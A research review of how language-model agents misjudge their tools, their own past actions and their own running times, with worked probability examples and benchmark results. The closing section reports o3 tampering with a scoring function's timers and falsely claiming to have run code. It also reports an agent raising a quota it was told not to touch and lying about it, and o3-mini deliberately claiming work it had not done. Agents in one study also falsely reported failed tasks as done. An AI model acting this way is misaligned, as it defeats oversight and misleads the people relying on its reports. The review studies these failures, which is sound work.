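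An agent with a new tool seldom has measured success rates for it, but it often has documentation. A record of someone using a tool shows one case, while documentation gives general rules about which options the tool accepts and what each does. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues compared documentation with such records in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (2023). They renamed 200 commands from Google's cloud platform, so that no model could have seen the new names in training, and wrote 50 questions that each required at least two commands. They scored the answers by F1, which is 1 if a model writes all the right commands and no wrong ones.

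With neither documentation nor examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.13, mostly because it could still use common Linux commands. The best set of worked examples raised this to 0.19, and documentation alone raised it to 0.45. Adding examples to the documentation lowered the score slightly, to between 0.42 and 0.44. In one case where the model had examples but no documentation, it specified a port with "-P", a habit carried over from a well-known Linux copying command, although the new tool required "--port".

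The questions tested whether a model could write the right command, not whether it knew what would happen when a particular account ran it. Hsieh and colleagues also used detailed manuals for a major commercial product. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that agents were highly vulnerable to incomplete documentation.

Real services can also have rules that agents overlook. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 231 tasks on 11 servers, including Google Maps, GitHub and Yahoo Finance. The agents reached the servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. GPT-5 did best, completing 43.72% of the tasks. This figure is a poor guide to current agents, because the benchmark excludes tasks that models could solve consistently and much stronger models have since appeared.

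To get a share price from the Yahoo Finance server, an agent had to enter two different dates, but models often mistakenly entered the same date as both the start and the end. Luo and colleagues then let models experiment freely with the tools before starting the tasks. After this, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on financial tasks rose from 55% to 62.5%, but it did worse on browser tasks. GPT-4.1 improved on browser tasks but not on financial ones.

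### When a tool changes

A tool can also change after an agent has learned to use it. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed tools' interfaces but not what the tools did. They renamed parameters, added outdated examples to the descriptions and listed similar tools beside the right one. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B then got 58% right on one set of 200 tasks. When a checking program told it what was wrong with each faulty call, it got 80.5%. In a separate run, asking it to try again without saying what was wrong raised its score only from 59% to 61%.

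The feedback worked because the checker could detect the faulty calls. Across two benchmarks, the changes caused 67 failures on tasks the model had previously got right, and in 65 of those failures the call was visibly invalid or incomplete. Agents cope less well when a tool accepts a wrong request. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

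Xu and colleagues studied this kind of silent change with a small calendar, a task list and an email service. In one test, an agent scheduled an event and correctly entered the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests", and the agent received a second scheduling task. If the agent used the old name, the service accepted the request but ignored the field and stored an event without participants. The agent's record of its first task accurately described its own action in its own setting, but the change made that record as unreliable for the second task as a record from someone on another system.

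Six models took these tests under two conditions, with complete and with incomplete documentation of the current interface. The incomplete documentation gave, for example, the range of a priority number but not which end of the range meant the highest priority. The table shows the share of final tasks that agents completed correctly.

| Agent's earlier experience | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
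|---|---|---|
| None | 88–100% | 63% |
| From the current version | 100% | 100% |
| From the other version | 26–49% | 23% |

Experience from the current version helped most when the documentation was incomplete, because it supplied what the documentation left out. But agents did worse with outdated experience than with none, whether or not the documentation was complete. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, agents told the user that the task was done.

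In the transport formula, z is the version of the service. Agents could often have found the version with one look, as in the restart example, but experienced agents rarely checked. At most 6% searched the documentation before making a change. Even when the tool definition in front of them listed the new field or value, they succeeded only 49% of the time. One model noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition and used it anyway, reasoning that "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." The success rate of agents with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

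Telling the agents that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation, placed directly after the request, raised success to 99% when the documentation was complete but had almost no effect when it wasn't. The most dependable remedy was to have agents read back what the service had stored and correct any mistake. This raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls as usual.

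These were small artificial services, each with a single change, and the six models did not include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every change without being told to and nearly always recovered, while three others never read changes back when the documentation was complete. Reading back works for a calendar entry because the agent can still correct it, but it can't prevent an outage that the change has already caused.

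## Why can a model mistake its own choice for evidence?

In the restart calculation, the administrators' 90% success rate could depend on their having read the logs first. Suppose a hung process causes half of all faults, a restart clears only those faults, and administrators restart the service in 90% of the hung cases and 10% of the rest. Then 90% of the recorded restarts succeed, but an agent with the same rights that restarts without reading the logs will succeed only half the time.

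An agent that expects to succeed 90% of the time is treating its own decision as a diagnosis. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of mistake a self-delusion. It concludes that a model that has learned to predict an expert's actions can't, in general, imitate the expert by carrying out its own predictions, even if it predicts the expert as well as the records allow.

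### The prize and the frog

Their simplest example has two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box she opened and what she found, but the records leave out what she knew beforehand.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the actor opens. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. When she opens box 1, the model can apply Bayes' rule:

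P(θ=1 | a=1) = P(a=1 | θ=1) P(θ=1) / [P(a=1 | θ=1) P(θ=1) + P(a=1 | θ=2) P(θ=2)]

= (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

So P(prize | a=1) = 1. This is correct, because the expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize was there.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, and it expects an expert to open either box with probability 1/2, so it picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it adds this choice to its history in the same form as an expert's choice, the same calculation makes it certain that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. Either way, it will find the prize only half the time.

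To avoid the mistake, the model has to treat its choice as an intervention. The expert's choice depended on θ, but the model's doesn't. The probability that the model picks box 1 is therefore some number q that is the same wherever the prize is, and it cancels out:

P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = (q × 1/2) / (q × 1/2 + q × 1/2) = 1/2.

The forecast of what is in the box follows from this:

P(prize | do(a=1)) = P(prize | θ=1, a=1) P(θ=1) + P(prize | θ=2, a=1) P(θ=2)

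= 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The term that drops out is P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have done a. Once the actor has opened the box and seen the outcome o, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

Both keep the last term, so the model can still learn where the prize is by looking in the box. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

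*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) adapts an example from Pearl in which the same term drops out. A farmer wants to know how a lawn sprinkler affects the slipperiness of the pavement. The season influences both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. She learns something about the season, and therefore about the rain, if she sees that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, but not if she sets it to ten minutes herself. When she sets it herself, she should therefore leave out the term for how its running time depends on the season.

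Whether to drop the term depends on whether the prize's location affects the choice or the choice affects the location. If someone put the prize in whichever box the player had already chosen, choosing box 1 would cause the prize to be there, and P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) would be 1. Records in which the opened box always held the prize are consistent with both possibilities, so a model can't tell from them alone which calculation applies to its own choice.

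### Repeating a bad choice

The mistake can do more damage when an agent acts many times. Ortega and colleagues simulated a five-armed bandit, a gambling machine with five levers called arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the other four 25%. An expert who knew which arm was best pulled it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The researchers gave the model all these probabilities, but not which arm was best, and had it imitate the expert for 20 rounds.

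Suppose the model first pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. If it treats the pull as an expert's choice, the pull makes arm 3 six times as likely as any other arm to be the best, because 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The missing reward divides that ratio by three, because 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. Together they double the ratio, so the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% even though the pull failed. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, only the missing reward counts as evidence, and the probability falls to about 8%.

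The simulation included three runs with each method. Each digit in the table is the arm the model chose in one round, and arm 1 is the best.

| Past actions treated as evidence | Past actions treated as interventions |
|---|---|
| 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

When the model treated its past actions as evidence, it found the best arm in one run. In another, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it received only five rewards. When it treated its past actions as interventions, it tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of every run. Three runs are too few to measure how often each method fails, but the doubled odds explain why a model can persist with a bad arm.

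The better method is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing trying new things against using what has worked. The agent samples a guess about which arm is best from its current probabilities, then does what the expert would do if that guess were right. Results gradually rule out bad guesses, and under broad conditions the agent comes to act like the expert.

### The same mistake in conversation

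When a language model writes a reply, its own words become part of the text from which it predicts what comes next. Ortega and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with an imagined conversation at a fast-food restaurant. An AI tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying that the menu has tacos, and the AI agrees. When the customer asks again, the AI again says cheeseburgers.

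People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu. A model trained on their text can reasonably treat such a sentence as evidence about the menu when someone else wrote it. The model makes a mistake if it guesses "cheeseburgers" and then treats its own guess as evidence too.

Suppose that a user writes the first and third words of an exchange, x₁ and x₃, and the model writes the second, x₂. Let θ now be whatever a human writer would have known but the model can't see. A model that treats all three words as evidence calculates

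P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₂ | θ, x₁) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ).

If the model treats its own word as an intervention, the term P(x₂ | θ, x₁) drops out. Its word still appears in the term for x₃, because the user's reply depends on what the model wrote. In the restaurant example, the model should learn about the menu from the customer's correction, not from its own earlier answer.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* how this could turn a guess into a persistent hallucination. A model that is unsure who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell". The text it is continuing then names Maxwell as the author, and the model may proceed as if this were established. Ortega and colleagues also warn that if developers later train a model on text that it generated, its own guesses will appear in the training data as if they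 were independent reports.

One suggestion is to think of a word written by someone else and the same word written by the model as two different symbols. The markers in a chat template could help a model tell them apart, but it would also have to learn to draw different conclusions from each.

The mistake matters less if the model can see what the expert knew. If the logs in an agent's context clearly show a hung process, treating the restart as further evidence of a fault adds almost nothing. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the effect to be negligible in many domains. They expect it to be large when the observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more, as when it must decide whether to restart without access to the logs.

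### Asking the expert what she would have done

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, a way to train a model not to make this mistake. It requires an expert during training who knows θ, which the model doesn't know. At each step, the model predicts what the expert would do, draws an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then says what she would have done at that point. Training raises the probability that the model gives to her answer, but the history continues with the model's action instead of hers. For observations, the model is trained to predict what actually happens.

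In the bandit, the model might pull arm 3 and receive nothing, after which the expert says she would have pulled arm 1. Over many games, the model's choice of arm 3 doesn't help it predict what she will say next, because it made that choice without knowing the best arm. The rewards do help, so a model that learns to predict her answers well will give weight to them and not to its own pulls.

DAgger, an older imitation learning algorithm, also asks an expert to correct the learner in situations the learner has reached. The corrections are meant to limit the errors that build up when the learner strays from situations the expert visited. Ortega and colleagues point out that limiting these errors becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But hidden knowledge causes a bias that neither a better learner nor more data can remove, so in that case the corrections are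 necessary.

The method doesn't work with recorded demonstrations alone. Suppose a recorded game begins with the expert pulling arm 1, but the model in training pulls arm 3. The record doesn't show what would have happened next in that game, or what the expert would have advised. The trainer can't switch to a recording that begins with arm 3, because a different arm may have been the best in that game. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of pulls and rewards would have this problem. The trainer needs assumptions about what the expert knew. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues regarded how to build these assumptions into training as an open question.

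Forum posts are recorded demonstrations too. The administrator may explain in her post why she restarted her service, but an agent can't learn from it what she would have done after the agent's own restart failed.

### When a good first move looks like a bad sign

Douglas and colleagues identified a related failure, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model is wrong about its own later actions, rather than about a hidden fact as in a self-delusion. It may avoid an action that would succeed if it followed through, because most people who took that action didn't follow through.

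They explain this mistake with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever she plays afterwards. Any other sequence loses.

Suppose that a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond have a 1/4 chance of choosing two more, so they win less often than those who start with a heart. Developers can try to turn the model into a good player by telling it that the game ended in a win and asking what the first card was. The answer is

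P(diamond | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

The model will choose a heart two-thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, it would win, because every winning game that starts with a diamond has diamonds in the next two rounds as well. So its prediction about the random players is correct but a poor guide to how the model itself would play. Similarly, an agent that would complete a long repair might avoid starting one because most people on record gave up halfway.

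Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on its own successful games. In the card game, the model starts with a diamond in 1/3 of its games and wins all of them. It starts with a heart in the other 2/3 and wins half of those. Half of its wins therefore start with a diamond, and after retraining it chooses a diamond half the time. Further rounds of retraining raise this to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating the process leads to an optimal strategy in any game with a limited number of states, actions and rounds, as long as the original model has some chance of choosing every action.

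Retraining can also remove self-delusions. It doesn't require an expert, but the agent has to act and see the results while the hidden fact varies independently of its choices. This is easier to arrange in a game than on a working server.

One test used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten were the same in every game, but those of the last five changed. The experts in the training games knew the whole code, so they opened the lock in at most 15 moves. A small model trained on their games had no access to the last five settings. It still treated its own moves as evidence that the lock would open, because in the training games an expert who flipped one of those switches was always right. In a simpler version with three unknown switches, the model predicted with near certainty that the lock would open after only four of the eight combinations were tried.

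Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the model's forecasts and the true probabilities, where 0 means they match. Retraining the model on its own games reduced the gap from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate at finding the code hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random moves found it 0.05% of the time. So nearly all of the model's skill came from the experts' records, but it needed results from its own moves to learn how often those moves would work.

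The other experiment trained a small model on every possible game of noughts and crosses, then had it play against an opponent that moved at random. A win scored 1 point and a draw half a point. When the model went first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. However, the measure of incoherence for these games fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees a fall only after many rounds, but the better scores could come just from training on winning games.

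Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep these failures. They could design the training data so that a powerful model is mistaken about what it can control. This would limit what the model can achieve as an agent, but it might also cause more accidents.

### Do current models make the mistake?

These experiments used very small models, and Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work. Large models often repeat their earlier actions and errors, as we would expect from the theory. However, a model can also repeat an action without taking it as evidence, just by continuing a pattern in the text.

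To study repetition, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of button presses and rewards from a ten-button bandit task. The last button pressed was repeated up to 100 more times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random.

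The small model behaved like the deluded model in Ortega and colleagues' bandit. But a random program had made the choices in the history, and the experiment recorded only which button the model chose next. It did not measure the probability the model assigned to each button being the best. A model that copied the most common word would have produced the same result. Schmied and colleagues compare the behaviour to the "copycat" bias in imitation learning and suspect that it comes from supervised pretraining. When they trained the small model by reinforcement learning on its own choices, its share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but remained high for histories with many more.

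The largest model had a different problem. When it played for itself, it tried about 65% of the ten buttons and then kept choosing the best of those. It was responding to the rewards, so this was a failure to explore rather than self-delusion. Making it try every button at the start brought its performance close to that of a standard bandit algorithm.

In other tests, models' own errors seem to cause more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. Each turn, the models had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then altered the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. They scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to the previous total, so an old error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. Models were still less accurate at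 turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models were no less affected, but the effect disappeared in recent models that reason before answering.

One explanation is that a text full of errors probably has a careless author, so a model trained to predict text predicts more errors. This resembles the card game, in which the model predicts its own later moves from those of other players. The test didn't check whether the models inferred anything about the author, though. The task also matters, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models kept an accurate count when they only had to add one each turn.

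*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) ran a wider set of tests on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. The tests put wrong answers into the models' earlier turns, or had the user suggest them, and then asked for a solution. Performance fell by 38% on problems about shapes and 40% on coding problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was affected even though it could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning first, so reasoning may protect models less here than it did with running totals. Across the study, performance fell by at least another 14% as repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

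Some of this fits the theory well, because a model that took each repetition as another report from somebody who knew the answer would become more confident each time. But wrong suggestions from the user also lowered performance. Under the theory, a user's words are evidence, so some of the problem may be deference to the user. Models also stuck to the approach in an earlier answer when that answer was correct and other good solutions existed. Copying can explain both findings without any mistaken belief about a hidden fact.

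Nam and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers didn't solve the problem. Adding made-up mistakes to the training conversations improved performance after bad contexts by 43–60% over the ordinary version. This training partly resembles counterfactual teaching, because the model must find the right answer when its apparent earlier answers in the conversation don't indicate what that answer is.

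Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found more direct signs of copying. They examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, and saw that each word of a new reply drew heavily on words at about the same position in the model's previous replies. They argue that agents imitate their own replies as if they were worked examples. Across eight test environments, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54 to 69 when the harness regularly deleted most of the history. The gain was largest in a maze, where the score rose from 39 to 83. Deleting the history also removes results that an agent might need, so the improvement suggests that repetition had been lowering the score more than losing those results did.

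*The belief-action gap in language model agents* comes closer to testing whether a model trusts an observation that nobody made. This 2026 study interrupted agents partway through their reasoning and added a sentence saying that the agent had rechecked the grid and that its second-choice move was correct. Agents that had been less than 95% likely to make their original choice nearly always switched to the second-choice move. When that probability was 95% or more, they still switched in 62.5% of cases. Neutral sentences had much less effect, so the content of the claim mattered. However, models have to rely on their earlier reasoning to solve long problems, and the added sentence reported a check. The switch would be a self-delusion only if the agent responded the same way to a bare choice, with no reported check.

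A direct test could use the two boxes. An experimenter would describe the same choice of box to a model in two ways, once as made by an informed expert and once as made at random by the model itself, and ask each time how likely the prize is to be in that box. A model that understood the difference would answer 1 for the expert and 1/2 for itself, while a deluded model would answer 1 both times. Copying alone wouldn't produce that pattern.

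To pass such a test outside the laboratory, a model would also have to recognise which words and actions were its own. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the brain sending its senses a copy of each movement command, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. Some Claude models seem to have a limited form of this ability. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters put an unlikely word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said it was an accident. When the experimenters also inserted a representation of the word into the model's earlier internal activity, the model said it had intended the word. But an agent that guesses which box to open does intend its choice, so it would also need to remember that it was guessing.

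## Do models apply facts about people to themselves?

An agent that plans to restart a service may need to tell its user how long the job will take. Its training text contains many reports of how long such jobs take people, but probably none of how long they take the agent. If it answers "about ten minutes", that may be the time a human administrator would need.

Running time is a useful test because a model can't work out its own speed from general reading. The speed depends on the hardware, the tools, the harness and how many other requests the provider is handling. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through a provider's network and 20 on a consumer graphics card. Some providers also offer the same model at different speeds, so a model could know its exact name and still not know how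 fast it was running. It also can't observe time passing as it writes unless a clock reading or timestamp appears in its context.

One can write a model's own time as

T_self = T_human / k,

where T_human is how long a person would take and k is how many times faster the model is. Text can supply a rough value for T_human. If the model then assumes that k is 1, it is applying a fact about people to itself. If it assumes some other wrong value, it has a separate but inaccurate estimate for itself. Both mistakes can produce an overestimate, so to tell them apart a researcher also has to ask the model how long a person would take.

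### Tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi gave 68 short tasks to GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. The tasks ranged from printing "hello world" to writing a regular-expression engine (a program that searches text for patterns), and included summaries, stories and logic puzzles. Garikaparthi first asked the model how long each task would take "you" to complete, then ran the task and timed it.

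In the median case, GPT-5's estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both models tended to give longer estimates for tasks that took longer, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35. The question may explain part of the overestimate, because it gave "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as example answers and many of the tasks took less than 20 seconds.

The two open models tended to underestimate instead. OLMo's median estimate was 0.55 times the actual time and Qwen's was 0.78 times, and neither model's estimates correlated significantly with the actual times. OLMo overestimated the time for the easiest tasks and underestimated it for the hardest. The open models could take much longer on a task than the two commercial ones, so the same vague guess of half a minute might be too high for GPT-4o and too low for OLMo and Qwen.

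Changing how long a model reasoned gave further evidence that its time estimates didn't follow its speed. GPT-5's median estimate was 7.8 times the actual time at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the longer running time, which happened to bring the actual time closer to the estimate. When Qwen wrote out its reasoning first, it produced three to five times as much text, but its estimates didn't account for the extra time, and the median fell to 0.59 times the actual time.

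Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were nearly always right about random pairs, in which one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then built 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder took less time. In one, a "hard" task about a medical report took 15.1 seconds and an "easy" short story took 22.2. GPT-5 was right about only 2 of the 11 pairs.

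Someone guessing at random would do that badly about 3% of the time. This suggests that GPT-5 was judging duration by apparent difficulty, but the evidence is weak. If all four models guessed at random, at least one would do as badly as GPT-5 about 12% of the time. The other three scored between 45% and 55%, and in four of the pairs the two times differed by less than a second.

The study ended with six longer tasks in which GPT-5 and GPT-4o worked as agents, for example by building a web page or debugging a project. GPT-5 finished each task in 41 to 75 seconds, but its forecasts were 5.9 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o finished two tasks within 12 seconds, and its forecasts for those were 11 and 15 times too long. Its other four runs lasted about ten minutes, and it forecast between 0.4 and 2 times the actual time. Afterwards, it estimated that two of those four runs had taken about 30 seconds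 and the other two even less. Twelve runs are too few to establish a typical error, and the errors in these runs were not consistent.

Feedback may have helped GPT-5. It overestimated how long five tasks would take it by a factor of 13.2 on average. After Garikaparthi told it how far off it had been on one task, it overestimated by a factor of 2.3 on five new tasks. The new tasks may have been easier to forecast, but the single measurement of its own speed may also have given GPT-5 a rough value for k.

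Garikaparthi describes the overestimates as human-scale durations but never asked the models how long a person would take. Some of the estimates are too low to fit that description. The regular-expression engine task took about 13 seconds in the tests, so an estimate six times too high would be less than a minute and a half. A programmer would need far longer. GPT-5 may already have had a separate estimate for itself, at least for harder tasks.

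### Forecasts by newer agents

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on much longer jobs, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks included exam questions, office work, software projects and research. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, run in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, run in Codex. Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take it, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

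| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times |

The typical miss counts overestimates and underestimates equally, so a forecast of 30 minutes for a 10-minute task and a forecast of 10 minutes for a 30-minute task both miss by a factor of three. All three agents had the same median forecast, although Sol's median running time was less than half of Fable's. This suggests they judged the size of the job with little regard to their own speed.

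An agent could miss by a factor of three because it always overestimates or because it can't tell long tasks from short ones. To separate these, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the equation

log T̂ = α + β log T + ε,

where T̂ is the forecast, T is the actual running time, α is a constant and ε is the remaining error. If β is 1, forecasts rise in proportion to running times. If β is 0, they don't vary with running time at all. The value was 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, so all three agents were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Sol's main fault was a steady overestimate by a factor of about three, compared with 1.3 for Fable and 1.4 for Astra. An operator could remove much of Sol's error by dividing its forecasts by three.

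Earlier agents were much worse at forecasting their own completion times when the tasks were all of one kind. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation. Both forecast about an hour and a half for most programs, and β was only 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and overestimated by a factor of four. On the programs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were about as far off as GPT-5.5's.

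These were older models, but the narrow range of tasks probably matters too. A forecaster who knows only the usual time for each kind of job can do well across 18 kinds of job but badly when every job is the same kind. More information about the particular job didn't make Opus 5 or Sol consistently more accurate. They forecast from the description alone, then with the documentation, and then with the documentation and a sandbox where they could use tools. Sol's forecasts grew longer as it received more evidence.

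### A person's time or the model's own?

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran the comparison that Garikaparthi's study lacked. In about 4,100 sessions, they asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates for a human professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Rewording the question by replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only 7% to 11%. Both models gave slightly shorter estimates for themselves than for a frontier AI agent.

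The gap grew with the size of the task. Neither model estimated that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but both estimated that they would be roughly ten times faster on long ones. One of the most extreme cases was rebuilding LuaJIT, which runs programs written in Lua. Fable 5 estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes, or 4,000 hours, for a person. Sol estimated 240 minutes for itself and 250,000 for a person. The main exception was a benchmark that requires operating a graphical desktop, where both models rated human experts above coding agents.

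So Fable 5 and Sol don't simply give a person's time as their own. Their forecasts imply that k is about 1 for short tasks and about 10 for long ones, and they were more accurate for longer tasks. If the models still apply human times to themselves, they probably do so mainly on short tasks, the only kind in Garikaparthi's main experiment.

Even for short tasks, equal estimates for a person and for the model don't prove that the figure came from reports about people. The study also didn't measure how long people took, so the estimates for people may be wrong too. It didn't ask Fable 5.1 or Astra the question.

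The models occasionally named the individual who had first done the job when explaining an estimate for a person, but when explaining estimates for themselves they just listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. This is consistent with them judging the size of a job without much regard for who will do it. However, a model's one-sentence explanation may not describe how it arrived at the number.

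### Judging time during and after a run

Estimating how long a finished task took should be easier for an agent, because it has a record of the run. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this with 23 tasks that each agent had already completed. When the agents could see the whole session, their estimates were close to the truth, and Sol's were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Turning off their tools or giving them a reconstructed transcript made little difference. But when the experimenters removed timestamps and other clues about time from the transcript, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and those of Fable 5.1 and Astra rose to about 2.6.

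The agents had evidently been getting the time from their transcripts. A testing program may print "Finished in 2.34s", and a list of files shows when the agent created each one. Like Lingens in the library, the agents worked out something about themselves from what they could see. In an earlier study of Claude Code, the number of events in the transcript correlated with running time (0.91) slightly better than the agents' own reports did (0.86).

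The missing time clues may not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because the experimenters also removed the models' encrypted reasoning from those transcripts. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from exam questions. With those questions excluded, estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. In 29 of its 46 answers without time clues, Astra gave no number until the experimenters asked again for a best estimate, which was reasonable if it couldn't tell.

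An agent can also check a clock while it works. In their main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on a task for a set time. Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. Astra did this even though its forecasts of its own running time were typically off by a factor of 2.9. In 14 of 158 runs with usable transcripts, however, Astra appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep rather than keep working.

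Fable tended to do most of its thinking before it checked the clock, and then to count from that first reading. On one chemistry question, it was supposed to work for 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before checking the clock. It still remembered the instruction, since it said it was checking to keep to the time the user had requested. It gave its answer 15 minutes into the run.

This last run took place in Codex, where the experimenters had moved Fable to see whether Claude Code caused its poor timekeeping. Fable still kept time poorly, and across 98 runs of the same tasks with the same requested times, it took a median of 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code. The provider changed too, so the harness may not account for all of the difference. Either way, Fable would need a different value of k in each setting, and it could not work out which one to use from its name alone.

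### Laptops and weekends

Models have also claimed to have done things only a person could have done. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had claimed during tests to have run code on a laptop, although it had no laptop. Users have also described o3 saying it had spent a weekend or an afternoon reading documents, in one case after 36 seconds of reading.

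People who discussed these claims disagreed about the cause. Some thought o3 was continuing the conversation as a human writer would. A person who reports a calculation may well have run it on a laptop, and one who has read many documents may have spent a weekend on them. Training teaches a model to say it is an AI, but the model may still fill in such details from human text. The weekend claims support this explanation, since hardly anyone would believe them, and o3 would gain nothing from being believed.

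Others blamed the way training had rewarded o3's answers. If a human or model grader can't check whether o3 ran any code, the grader may find an answer more convincing, and score it higher, when it claims that o3 ran code to check the result. Reinforcement learning would then make such claims more common, whether or not they were true.

In other settings, METR detected attempts to cheat the scoring in about 1% of o3's task attempts, according to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. One task asked o3 to make a piece of code run faster, and in 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring function, sometimes by replacing the timing functions so that they would record an implausibly short time. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an agent raised a computing quota from 100 credits to 500 after being told not to change it. It later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original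 limit, a lie that confusion about being a person doesn't explain.

Halstead and Westover found similar behaviour in o3-mini, a smaller model, which sometimes claimed to have done things it couldn't do. On some difficult requests, its written reasoning often showed that it intended to deceive. They suggest this could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its policies, but they also consider other explanations. If a model writes that it can't do a task and then claims to have done it, it is not mistaken about its own abilities.

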